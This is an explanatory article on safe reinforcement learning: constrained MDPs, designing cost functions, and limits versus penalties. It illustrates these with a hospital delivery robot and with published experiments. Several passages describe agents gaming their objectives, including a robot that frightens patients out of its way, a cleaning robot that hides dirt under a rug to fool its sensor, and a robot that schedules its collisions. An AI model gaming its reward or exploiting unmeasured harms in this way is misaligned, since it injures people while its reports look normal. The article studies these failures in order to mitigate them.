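# Separate cost signals in safe reinforcement learning

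## Reward, return and the place of a second signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a number, the reward, which measures how well the task is going, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors would injure a person or wreck a machine. Many of its methods give the agent a second number, the cost, which is positive when a situation counts as unsafe. The designer keeps the cost separate from the reward and usually limits how much of it may build up.

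Nearly all the mathematics of the cost is the same as that of the reward, and one example is enough to introduce it.

### A delivery robot in a corridor

Suppose a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to a ward, along a corridor that patients and nurses also use. Time is divided into one-second steps. The state at each step includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed, where the people are and which way they are walking. The action is the robot's next move, such as speeding up, steering left or stopping. The environment (the corridor, the people and the robot's own motors) then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. Researchers call this condition the Markov property, and a problem with these parts a Markov decision process, or MDP. The designer has to define the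 state so that the condition holds. If the state leaves out how fast people are walking, two situations that look the same to the robot can have quite different futures.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Training consists of changing the policy.

Let the reward be −1 for every step on the way and +100 on arrival. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, so that a reward t steps ahead has the weight γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, the 100 points for arrival are worth about 82 if the ward is twenty steps away and about 67 if it is forty steps away, so discounting adds its own pressure to hurry. The return is the expected sum of all these discounted rewards:

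J_R(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The E stands for an average over all the trips the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Some authors also use "return" for the total of a single trip, and the difference matters a lot when trips can end in accidents.

A value function is the return counted from a given state onwards, V(s), or from a given state and first action, Q(s, a). Learning algorithms estimate these values because the reward from a single step gives little information about an action's later effects. The robot loses one point on the current step whether it overtakes a slow patient or waits behind her. The gain from overtaking, or the collision, comes several steps later, and the estimate of Q lets the robot take these later outcomes into account when it chooses.

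### How an average can accept an accident

In the corridor, the robot could follow a hurried policy or a patient one. Under the hurried policy, it drives at full speed, weaves between people and arrives in 20 steps. Under the patient policy, it slows down near people, waits for them to pass and arrives in 40. Without discounting, a trip without a collision earns 80 points under the hurried policy and 60 under the patient one. If the hurried robot hits somebody on one trip in 100, the patient robot does so on one in 10,000, and the designer subtracts 1,000 points for a collision, the hurried policy has a return of 80 − 10 = 70 and the patient policy has a return of 60 − 0.1 = 59.9.

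Training that maximises the return will settle on the hurried policy, which causes about ten collisions in every thousand trips. The learning has worked as intended, because the twenty seconds saved on every trip add up to more points than the occasional injury takes away. The hurried policy stops scoring higher only when the fine for a collision exceeds roughly 2,020 points, which the designer could calculate only by knowing both collision rates beforehand.

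A hurried trip scores either 80 points or −920, never the average of 70, and the return does not distinguish this policy from one that scores 70 every time. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such an objective risk-neutral because it ignores the variance of the rewards and everything else about their distribution except the mean. They reproduce an example from Heger (1994) with three states and two policies. One policy has a return of 311 + 2γ but can score as low as 44 + 2γ, while the other always scores 310 + 2γ. Maximising the return selects the first policy, which averages one point more than the second but can score 266 points less.

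### What counts as safe reinforcement learning

García and Fernández's definition is still the usual starting point. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise the return in problems where the system has to work reasonably well "and/or respect safety constraints" during "the learning and/or deployment processes". Both uses of "and/or" make the definition broad. It includes a method that crashes a simulated robot thousands of times before producing a careful policy, as well as one that is careful from the first step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the agent satisfies the constraints during both training and deployment. Few learning methods meet that literally, so it matters which of the two periods a result covers.

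García and Fernández sorted the literature into two branches. Methods in the first change the optimisation criterion, the quantity that training maximises. Methods in the second keep the criterion but change exploration, the process by which the agent tries actions whose effects it does not yet know. They acknowledge that the branches overlap, since an agent with a new criterion will also explore differently.

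Exploration can be dangerous because a learner that starts with no knowledge acts partly at random. In a common scheme called ε-greedy, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. A robot learning this way in the corridor would have to run into people before it had any reason to rate doing so as bad. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments no agent can avoid bad states entirely without some outside knowledge. A designer can supply that knowledge as examples to start from, as demonstrations from which to derive a whole policy, or through a teacher who gives advice when the agent asks or steps in unasked. For instance, the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began its search from neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. Another approach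 keeps the return as the objective and uses a measure of risk to make dangerous actions less likely during exploration.

The branch that changes the criterion has four groups. The worst-case criterion ranks policies by the worst outcome they can produce. Risk-sensitive criteria balance the return against a measure of risk, and a parameter β sets the weight given to risk. The constrained criterion still maximises the return, but only among policies that satisfy certain constraints. The fourth group comes mostly from finance and includes value-at-risk, the level of loss that an outcome exceeds only with a given small probability.

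The worst-case criterion can be a poor guide to safety because it doesn't account for how often each disaster happens. In the corridor, a collision is possible under either policy, and the worst hurried trip scores −920 while the worst patient trip scores −940. The hurried policy therefore ranks higher under this criterion.

A cost signal appears in two places in this scheme. One is the risk-sensitive criterion that García and Fernández call the weighted sum of return and risk, in which training maximises the return minus β times a risk term ω. Many choices of ω need no new signal. For example, an algorithm can compute the variance of the rewards from rewards it already has. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) instead took ω to be the probability of ending in an error state, which requires a signal that marks the error states. They used a cost of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere, and the weighted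 sum then combines the resulting risk with the return into one number.

The second signal can also enter through the constrained criterion, which keeps it separate from the return. A constraint on the second signal limits which policies are admissible, and the agent maximizes return among those. In 2015, García and Fernández defined this criterion broadly, and much of the work they listed under it used no separate cost. Some authors required the return itself to stay above a minimum, or its variance to stay below a maximum. Others required that the robot could always get back to where it started, with a probability that the user chose. The most practical case was a tax-collection system for New York State, whose constraints were legal, commercial and staffing limits. García and Fernández also had reservations about the whole group, including the difficulty of choosing a threshold.

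### The constrained Markov decision process

That option has a precise form. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is an MDP with a cost function c(s, a) and a cost limit d added to it. The cost return has the same shape as the return, with costs in place of rewards:

J_C(π) = E_π[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

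A policy is feasible if it meets the cost limit. When there are several costs, such as one for collisions and another for draining the battery, each has its own limit, and a feasible policy must meet all of them. Kushwaha and colleagues note the assumption that at least one feasible policy exists. If the collision limit is lower than any policy can achieve, the problem has no solution.

Notation and discounting vary between papers. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the limit as ξ and give the cost its own discount factor. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns learning from a fixed set of recorded runs, uses κ for the limit and sums the costs of a finite run without discounting.

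In the corridor example, suppose the cost is 1 on the step where the robot hits somebody and 0 on every other step, and the reward no longer includes a penalty for collisions. The hurried policy now has J_R = 80 and, with no discounting and at most one collision per trip, J_C = 0.01. The patient policy has J_R = 60 and J_C = 0.0001. If the hospital sets d = 0.001, or one collision in a thousand trips, the hurried policy exceeds the limit and is ruled out, however fast it is.

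But the robot can do better than the patient policy and stay within the limit by choosing at random at the pharmacy door, hurrying on one trip in eleven on average. This policy has a return of about 61.8 and a cost return of exactly 0.001, the most the limit allows. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a CMDP may not. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman with the general result that a finite CMDP has an optimal stationary policy, meaning one that applies the same probabilities whenever the agent is in a given state, and that this policy may have to randomise. They connect the need for randomness with several constraints at once, but one constraint can be enough, as in the corridor example.

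Small problems can also be solved exactly by linear programming. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted. The return is then the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the cost return, which must stay within its limit, is the sum of x(s, a) · c(s, a). The visits to each state must also equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals. All of this is linear in x, so standard software can find the best x. In each state, the policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to x(s, a). The method requires known transition probabilities and a separate variable for every pair of state and action. In a corridor full of moving people, the probabilities are unknown and there are too many states to list, so the field relies on learning.

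The standard reference for constrained Markov decision processes is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), and García and Fernández cite work of his from as early as 1992. The book's publisher describes a single controller with several objectives, among them short delays, few losses and high throughput, which has to minimise one cost while keeping the others within bounds. These are concerns of network engineering, and the formalism did not begin as a theory of safety. "Cost" there means any quantity one would like to keep down, so the same formalism can be used to count lost packets or injured patients.

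It became the common formalism of safe reinforcement learning later, partly through deliberate effort. In November 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* that researchers standardise on constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. OpenAI released a set of test environments with the paper. The accompanying post, *Safety Gym* (2019), conceded that the field had not yet agreed on the right formalism. Within constrained reinforcement learning, however, Ray and colleagues could already call the CMDP the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies are feasible.

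Ray and colleagues also claimed that cost functions can express a very wide range of constraints. They derived this from the reward hypothesis, which holds that reward functions can describe everything people mean by goals and purposes. The derivation seems fair, but if the hypothesis is true, a single reward could in principle cover safety as well, so the case for a second signal has to rest on something else. They acknowledged that the CMDP defines which policies are acceptable and best, but does not by itself provide a way to stay within the limit while the agent is still learning.

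The proposal largely prevailed. Wachi and colleagues count a limit on the expected sum of costs among the most popular of the seven constraint formulations they review, and Kushwaha and colleagues call the CMDP approach the prevalent formalism of recent years. New papers tend to state it in their preliminaries, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to convenience. The cost return has the same structure as the return, so theory and algorithms made for one carry over to the other. *SGPC* (2026), a method that reuses stored experience, for example, defines one action-value function for the reward and another for the cost, using the same formula with a single letter changed.

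## The cost function: turning unsafe situations into numbers

A cost function c(s, a) assigns a number to each step. The number is zero if the designer considers action a safe in state s, and positive otherwise. Some papers make the cost depend only on the state. Others also include the next state, which suits collisions because whether a robot hits someone also depends on where that person walks. The cost is usually nonnegative, so that safe steps cannot offset a collision. Like the reward function, the cost function is part of the problem definition. The designer writes it, a simulator or a set of sensors evaluates it at every step, and the learning algorithm receives the resulting numbers.

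In most of machine learning, "cost function" is another name for the training loss, the error that an algorithm reduces by adjusting a network's parameters. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) uses both a cost and a loss. The cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. The loss is the squared error of a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost. This loss can fall to zero even if a robot runs into somebody on every trip, because it measures only how accurately the critic predicts the collisions.

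Control engineers often use "cost" to mean a reward with its sign changed, so minimising the cost is the same as maximising the reward. The −1 that the delivery robot receives for each step is a cost in that sense, but it belongs in the reward because it measures how well the task is going.

Risk in the sense of variance is also different, because a robot that hit somebody at the same spot on every trip could have no variance in its total reward.

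### Error states and the probability of reaching one

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, based their method on the difference between variance and danger. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to use the same number for an explosion that could kill people. They also wanted to control the probability of an accident. A large negative reward discourages explosions, but the user still doesn't know how likely one is.

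Some states are error states, and a run ends when it reaches one. A run can also end harmlessly, as when the robot arrives at the ward. The risk of a state x under a policy π, written ρ(x), is the probability that a run starting in x ends in an error state. To express this probability as a sum of costs, the method adds an extra state η. After any ending, the process moves to η and stays there. The move from an error state to η costs 1, and every other step costs 0.

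A run that reaches an error state therefore pays 1 exactly once, since nothing leads back from η, and any other run pays nothing. The undiscounted total C of a run is either 1 or 0, and its average is the probability of a 1:

E[C] = 1 · P(error) + 0 · P(no error) = ρ(x)

Assigning the cost when the agent leaves an error state makes the formula hold even for a run that begins in one, where the risk is 1 by definition but the agent never enters the state. The equality holds only if costs are undiscounted, because discounting makes their sum smaller than the probability.

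A cost limit d therefore caps the probability of an error, and Geibel and Wysotzki apply it in every starting state of interest. García and Fernández filed the work under weighted sums of return and risk, but the weighted sum is only the means of searching for a policy that meets the limit:

V_ξ(x) = ξ · V(x) − ρ(x)

The weight ξ multiplies only the value, so at ξ = 0 only the risk counts, and the reward gains influence as ξ grows. The learner keeps one table of estimates for the reward, Q, and another for the cost, Q̄. After each step, it moves each estimate part of the way towards the reward or cost it just observed plus the matching estimate for the next state, assuming it will next take the action with the highest ξQ − Q̄.

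The search starts at ξ = 0, which produces a policy with roughly the minimum risk and shows whether the risk limit can be met. Once the policy has settled, the algorithm raises ξ slightly and continues from its current estimates. It stops when the risk in some state exceeds the limit. At any fixed ξ, the method is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, provided that reward and cost use the same discount factor. However, the user chooses the acceptable risk instead of the penalty, and the search finds the weight ξ.

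Geibel and Wysotzki call the algorithm heuristic. It considers only deterministic policies, so it would miss the corridor robot's best option, which was to hurry at random on one trip in eleven. When the two discount factors differ, it can also oscillate between policies without settling.

### A grid world and a feed tank

Their first test was a grid of 6 by 6 cells in which the 11 cells along two adjacent edges were error states. One goal was in the corner next to the error cells, and the other was in the opposite corner, far from them. A move went in one of the three wrong directions with probability 0.21. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9, so reaching a goal sooner was worth more. The limit on the risk was 0.13.

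The minimum-risk policy kept the risk in all 25 cells outside the error region below the limit and had an average value of 0.442. From some cells near the dangerous goal, it headed for the distant goal instead. The policy that maximised value alone reached 0.46, but the risk in two cells next to the error region rose above 0.13. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that Geibel and Wysotzki describe as lying between these two. It also kept all 25 cells within the limit. Even the most cautious policy gave up only about 4 per cent of the attainable value, so this grid is more a test of the mechanism than of a hard choice between reward and safety.

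The second test came from process engineering. A feed tank evens out a fluctuating inflow before the liquid reaches a distillation column. At each of 16 steps, the controller chose one of 21 outflow rates F between 0.55 and 1.05. The column worked best at 0.8, so the reward was −(F − 0.8)². The tank level started at 0.4 and had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. If it left that range, the run ended with a cost of 1.

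A controller that always chooses 0.8 has a return of zero, the best possible, and zero variance, whatever happens to the tank. Geibel and Wysotzki confirmed that methods based on the spread of the return fail here. They ran Neuneier and Mihatsch's 1999 risk-sensitive algorithm, and it settled on always choosing 0.8, however cautious they set it to be.

For comparison, Geibel and Wysotzki used an optimisation method by Li and colleagues (2002), which computes a fixed schedule of outflows in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one controller that also produced a fixed schedule and another that could react to the measured tank level. Each of their figures below is the squared deviation from the ideal outflow, averaged over ten training runs, so smaller is better.

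| Method | Reacts to tank level | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | no | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Geibel and Wysotzki, fixed schedule | no | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Geibel and Wysotzki, reacting | yes | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The reacting controller did best at both limits, but it used information that Li and colleagues' schedule did not. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one. The main advantage of learning was that it could be applied to more problems, since Li and colleagues' method assumed linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. In a harder version, where the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within bounds, learning still worked, but the lowest risk it reached was 0.062, so it produced no policy that would meet a limit of 0.05.

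The fixed schedule also required a state that contained more than the time. The time was enough for the reward, which depended only on the current outflow. But the cost also depended on earlier outflows, because a tank that has released little for several steps is more likely to overflow. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore had to add all past actions to the state so that the Markov property held for the cost as well.

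### Binary and graded costs

Geibel and Wysotzki's cost has only two values, and many later papers also use a two-valued cost. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses 1 for an unsafe transition and 0 otherwise in all its comparisons. According to the paper, graded costs, such as one based on a car's distance from the edge of the road, rely too heavily on knowledge of the particular task and can be unworkable in complex tasks. A two-valued cost transfers more easily to related tasks.

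The drawback is that all accidents count the same. Suppose one version of the delivery robot brushes against a sleeve on two trips in 100, while another knocks a patient over on one trip in 100. If any contact has a cost of 1, their average cost returns are 0.02 and 0.01, so the robot that knocks people over is rated as safer.

A graded cost is higher for more serious violations. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of test tasks built on the video game Doom, makes the cost rise with the height of a fall or the number of bystanders harmed. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark with simulated robots, uses both binary and graded costs. Exceeding a speed limit or touching the ground with a restricted limb has a binary cost. In some hazard regions, the cost increases as the robot goes deeper, and in one task it is zero up to a certain height and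 then grows as the robot rises further.

A graded cost can also rank harms wrongly. If the hospital sets the cost of each contact equal to its impact speed in metres per second, twenty touches at 0.1 have a total cost of 2, while a single collision at 1.5, which could break an old man's hip, has a cost of 1.5. Squaring the speed changes the totals to 0.2 and 2.25, so the collision has the higher cost. Any such scale determines how many light touches equal one heavy blow, and someone has to choose that ratio and justify it.

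### Events, steps and endings

The designer also has to decide what to count. Suppose the hospital forbids the robot to enter a zone in front of the operating theatre, and the cost function adds 1 for every one-second step in the zone and 1 for every step in contact with a person. A robot that drives with one wheel just inside the zone for ten seconds gets a total cost of 10. A robot that hits a nurse at full speed and bounces clear within one step gets a total cost of 1. The collision is counted as one tenth as serious purely because it is over sooner. Halving the length of a step would double the first total to 20 and could leave the second at 1.

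Assigning a cost once per event makes the total independent of duration, which is sometimes a problem. A robot that cuts across a corner of the zone for a second incurs the same cost as one that stays there all afternoon. Once the robot is inside, staying adds no cost, and if it might need to return later, leaving risks a second one.

Geibel and Wysotzki avoided the choice by ending the run at the first error. Wang and colleagues get a similar effect inside the cost critic, whose target is

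Q_c(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_c(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. When c is 1 the second term vanishes, so nothing after the first unsafe step counts. That suits an explosion, after which there is little left to measure. In the corridor, it gives the same score to a robot that hits one person and stops and to one that hits the same person and ploughs on into three more. If the run continues and the cost goes on counting, the totals are 1 and 4.

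Ending a run also changes the total reward, lowering it if the remaining rewards would have been positive and raising it if they would have been negative. In the grid world, an agent that entered an error cell could no longer reach the goal, so the reward already discouraged errors a little. In the feed tank, every reward was zero or negative, and Geibel and Wysotzki gave error states a value of zero, so the reward did not discourage an overflow.

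The delivery robot can even score higher by having an accident. If a crowd blocks the corridor and the ward is 120 steps away, finishing the trip scores 100 − 120 = −20, while a collision that ends the trip at once scores about zero. Only the cost penalizes the collision, and if the limit is one collision in a thousand trips, training can produce a robot that has its permitted collisions on exactly the trips when the corridor is full of people.

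### Charging for near misses

A cost that appears only at the moment of an accident gives little help in avoiding it. The cost critic has to work out which earlier steps were to blame, from what may be very few examples. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, found that two standard algorithms kept causing violations in OpenAI's Safety Gym even after training had settled and with a cost limit of zero. One was CPO, which checks each policy update against the limit. The other was PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier on the cost. They suspected the cost function and tried a denser one. With D(s) for the distance to the nearest hazard, it was

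c = max(D(previous state) − D(current state), 0)

so the robot paid on every step that brought it closer to a hazard. CPO quickly reached zero violations but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero and kept a satisfactory reward. When they charged a flat 1 for any step towards a hazard, violations again fell to zero or nearly so, but the reward collapsed under both algorithms. The same cost can therefore suit one learning method and ruin another.

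He and colleagues then had a program search for a cost to add to the original one. It evolved small networks over several generations, keeping those that led to the fewest real violations. The best network assigned a cost to positions just outside a hazard, much like a safety margin. A margin of three times the hazard's size, which they set by hand, also eliminated violations but reduced reward more. In most of their tests, both algorithms reached zero violations with the new cost, though CPO never learned to do anything useful with a four-legged robot. The combined cost never fell to zero, so training still failed to meet its formal limit after real violations had stopped, but the added cost kept pushing the agent away from hazards.

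In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) store the risky regions the agent has already encountered and add a cost as an early warning when it comes near them. This counteracts a cost critic that predicts too little future cost. They report far fewer violations at a similar level of reward. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) instead starts from recorded runs with a single cost of 1 at the final unsafe step, and presents a method that learns to spread that cost over the steps that led there.

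Sparse costs can also cause technical problems. *COP-Q* (2026), a method for robot control, combines several estimates of future reward and safety by using the correlations among them. When the safety signal recorded only whether the robot was still upright, the safety estimates became nearly identical and the calculation became unstable. The method was then no safer than a simpler baseline, and training was erratic for two of the simulated robots. This was a weakness of one algorithm, but it shows that a cost that is clear to a person can still be hard to learn from.

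If the cost of a near miss is too high, safer behaviour in the corridor can score worse than a collision. Suppose each step within half a metre of a person has a cost of 0.1, and a collision adds 1. At one step per second, rolling slowly behind a patient for twenty seconds has a total cost of 2. Driving straight into her has a cost of only 1.1, because the robot spends one step near her before the collision. The hospital's limit of 0.001 also no longer corresponds to one collision in a thousand trips, since near misses now count towards it. One remedy is to give near misses a separate cost and limit.

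### Several costs or one sum

Adding different harms into one cost lets the agent cause more of one if it causes less of another. Suppose the hospital would accept 0.001 collisions per trip and, separately, half a second per trip in the forbidden zone. If it adds the two costs and sets the limit at 0.501, a robot that never enters the zone may hit somebody on every second trip. Weighting a collision 500 times as heavily as a second in the zone, with a limit of 1, is much better, but a robot that stays out of the zone may still have twice the intended number of collisions. Separate limits on collisions and time in the zone would rule out both robots.

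*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) measured this kind of exchange. Its method trains one policy that accepts different cost budgets after training. In a task where a simulated car pushes a box past hazard areas and pillars, loosening only the hazard budget led to a hazard cost of 7.86 and a pillar cost of 1.03, while loosening only the pillar budget led to costs of 1.40 and 5.23. The sums are about 8.9 and 6.6, and neither shows how much of the cost came from hazards and how much from pillars.

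Separate budgets reduced the return only slightly. With equal budgets for the two harms, the car had a return of 5.16 and a total cost of 9.42, compared with 5.3 and 12.4 for a version of the method with one budget for the combined cost. Separate costs make more work for the designer, who has to set a limit for each one, and for the algorithm, which has to predict each one.

### Dangers the designer left out

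A cost function can also miss a danger that the designer didn't think of. Suppose the hospital assigns a cost only to contact between the robot and a person, and the robot learns in training to accelerate straight at people, who jump aside. It arrives in 22 steps, scores 78 points and touches somebody on one trip in 1,000, which is exactly the limit. Occasionally a patient falls while getting out of the way, but the cost for that trip is zero because the robot didn't touch anyone.

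The best policy within the limit had been the random mixture of hurrying and waiting, with about 61.8 points, so training will now produce a policy that frightens people instead. The limit contributed to this. Without it, training would have produced the ordinary hurried policy, which scores 80 points, and the collisions would have shown up in the hospital's records. The limit ruled that policy out and left intimidation as the fastest permitted way to reach the ward.

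This happens because training ranks the policies that meet the limit by reward alone. If two of them have the same measured cost and one gains extra reward through an unmeasured harm, training favors the harmful one. This incentive exists only when the harm increases the reward. Scratching the paint doesn't, so leaving scratches out of the cost merely makes the robot careless about them. Leaving out a harm that saves time gives the robot an incentive to cause it, so a designer looking for gaps would do well to start with harms that would get the robot to the ward sooner.

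*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with agents that plan inside a learned simulator of their surroundings, distinguishes omitted hazards from underestimated ones. An omitted hazard is missing from the reward, cost and constraints, while an underestimated hazard is included in the cost but appears smaller in the simulator than it is. Either error can be present even when the agent meets the cost condition inside the simulator.

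*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example of underestimated cost. An agent chooses once between a safe action, with a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and an unsafe action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0. The simulator has never encountered the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent picks the unsafe action, the real cost exceeds the limit, and the multiplier goes up. But the multiplier acts on the predicted costs, which are equal, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action however large the multiplier grows.

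An engineer would at least see the multiplier growing and know that something was wrong. In the corridor, the actual cost recorded when a patient falls is also zero, so the multiplier does not rise and every reading looks normal.

A cost function can also target the right danger but measure it badly. He and colleagues tried using the plain change in distance, D(previous state) − D(current state), without the rule that stopped it from going below zero. The cost was then positive when the robot moved towards a hazard and negative when it moved away. Without discounting, the costs over a run add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. A robot could therefore drive straight through a hazard and still meet a limit of zero, provided it finished no closer to a hazard than it began. In their experiments, neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian reduced real violations to zero with this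 cost, which He and colleagues attributed to the negative values.

The reward may contain gaps of the same kind. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when an agent collects reward in a way the rules allow but the designer never intended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases roughly into those where the reward is flawed and those where the designer left some constraint implicit. The first kind usually needs a new reward and the second an explicit constraint or a fix to the environment, though the boundary is fuzzy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a bad reward.

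*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a cost as a fix for specification gaming. A simulated cleaning robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one patch at a time, or cover a patch with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so it counts a covered patch as clean. Osei trained a standard learning agent on the sensor's readings for 500 episodes. In its final run, the agent covered two patches, delivered nothing to the bin and scored 23 out of a possible 24.

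She then added a cost of 1 for each covered patch and 1 more if the robot was still carrying dirt when time ran out. Training subtracted twice this cost from the reward, so it acted as a fixed penalty and not as a limit. The new agent covered nothing, delivered two patches and again scored 23. In this grid, every gain in the sensor's score must equal the number of patches delivered plus the cost:

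sensor gain = patches delivered + cost

Osei gives this as 3 = 2 + 1 for the second agent. That agent covered nothing, so the remaining 1 must be a patch it was still carrying at the end, although she writes that this behaviour had disappeared. The first agent's figures do not quite agree either, because a score of 23 is a gain of 3 over the starting score of 20, but her check of the formula uses a gain of 2.

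The experiment used only one layout and one final run for each agent, and the cost was not the only change. The second agent also trained for 300 more episodes, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of real cleaning. In an earlier version, the program overwrote those demonstrations partway through training, and the agent's real cleaning fell back towards the first agent's level. The cost seems to have removed the incentive to hide dirt, while the demonstrations gave the agent a better behaviour to learn.

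Osei wrote the cost after identifying both tricks. If it had counted only covering, the robot could still have gained a point by picking up a patch and never delivering it. She also proves that if a hard rule kept the cost from exceeding some number K, the patches delivered would fall short of the sensor gain by at most K in every episode, but she did not train an agent under such a rule. The proof works because a patch can leave the sensor's view in only three ways, and the cost counts the two that are tricks. A hospital corridor has no such complete list, so somebody has to think of blocking a fire door or holding up a resuscitation team before the cost can include it.

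## Separate cost or penalty: the arguments

Osei's cleaning robot had a separate cost, but training subtracted it from the reward at a fixed weight, so the agent still maximised one number. Such a penalty is the obvious alternative to a limit, and it works with any ordinary learning algorithm, so anyone who prefers a limit has to justify the added complexity. They usually give four arguments. The first is that people can state an acceptable accident rate more easily than how much reward an accident should subtract. The second is that designers who set a penalty don't know how much risk will result. The third is that designers should not trade some harms for output at all. The fourth is that a limit can stay the same when the task reward changes, whereas a penalty needs retuning.

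### One choice with two actions

Suppose that on every trip the delivery robot comes to a waiting area where patients are sitting. It can go round, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, or cut through, for a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. The hospital sets the limit at 0.2 crossings per trip. A policy in this example is just a number p, the probability of cutting through, and

J_R = 1 + p  and  J_C = p

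More crossings mean more reward, so the best feasible policy uses the whole allowance. The robot cuts through on 20 per cent of trips and has a return of 1.2.

If we replace the limit with a penalty w for each crossing, cutting through scores 2 − w and going round scores 1. The robot always cuts through if w is below 1 and never does if w is above 1. If w is exactly 1, the two actions score the same, so the robot does equally well whether it crosses on every trip, on no trips or on one trip in five. No value of w makes crossing on one trip in five, the policy that the limit produced, the only best policy.

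### A rate or a price

Ray and colleagues defend limits by appeal to safety engineering, which they describe as keeping a system away from the circumstances that lead to harm. The feed tank fits this description. Li and colleagues had specified a required probability that the tank would stay within its bounds, and Geibel and Wysotzki could turn that number directly into a limit on the risk. A penalty would have required someone to decide how many squared units of outflow an overflow was worth. The reviewer who summed up *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) for NeurIPS similarly wrote that designers can typically put constraints into the reward, but that stating them directly is often much easier.

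A limit on collisions still implies a trade-off between collisions and time, and the terms can be surprising. In the corridor, the hurried policy stopped being worthwhile only when the penalty reached about 2,020 points per collision, so each extra collision that the limit allows gains the robot about that many points. Since the robot loses one point per second, this equals about 34 minutes. A hospital manager might approve one collision in a thousand trips without much thought, yet be appalled to learn that each collision saves about half an hour of robot time. Both figures describe the same policy. A collision rate is easier to state than a penalty, and easier to check later against an incident log, but the manager may still choose the wrong rate.

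Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, prefer to show people the available choices before anyone decides between them. They point out that the engineers who build a self-driving car are mostly not ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for its use. In the scheme they favour, the system computes the best policies for every weighting of the objectives and picks the one that fits the current weighting. An overseer then reviews the results and adjusts the choice. The hospital could see how delivery times vary with the collision rate before it chose a maximum rate or a penalty per collision. This scheme requires separate signals but not a limit on collisions.

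### The size of the risk

Geibel and Wysotzki objected that with large negative rewards, the user still doesn't know how likely an accident is. In the waiting-area example, penalties of 0.1 and 0.9 both lead to a policy that crosses on every trip, and penalties of 1.1 and 100 both lead to one that never crosses. To predict the crossings from the penalty, the designer would have to know that the shortcut is worth exactly one point. In a real task, the designer would have to know the rewards and accident rates of policies that training has not yet found.

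Ray and colleagues argue that a designer cannot work out, before running the algorithm, which penalty will produce a desired level of safety, or what level of safety a given penalty will produce. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

A simple and good answer is to train the agent, count the accidents and change the penalty, which is roughly what Geibel and Wysotzki's search does when it raises ξ until the risk gets too high. But this requires recording accidents separately from the reward and having an acceptable number in mind, which amounts to using a cost and a limit. So this claim still holds, although it supports keeping a separate record more directly than it supports any particular training method.

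Trial and error can also cause harm if training takes place outside a simulator. Ray and colleagues object that a fixed penalty, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy, doesn't account for safety while the agent is still learning. A cost limit helps only if the algorithm also stays within it during exploration.

### Harm against yield

Geibel and Wysotzki base the moral claim on a chemical plant, where they thought it wrong to combine deaths in an explosion and the plant's yield in a single number. Yet their own limits trade risk for yield. In the feed-tank test, the reacting controller kept the outflow much closer to the ideal under the looser limit, and the column ran more steadily because that limit allowed twice as many failures. They acknowledge that avoiding error states completely is impossible in general, and that one can only hope to control the risk.

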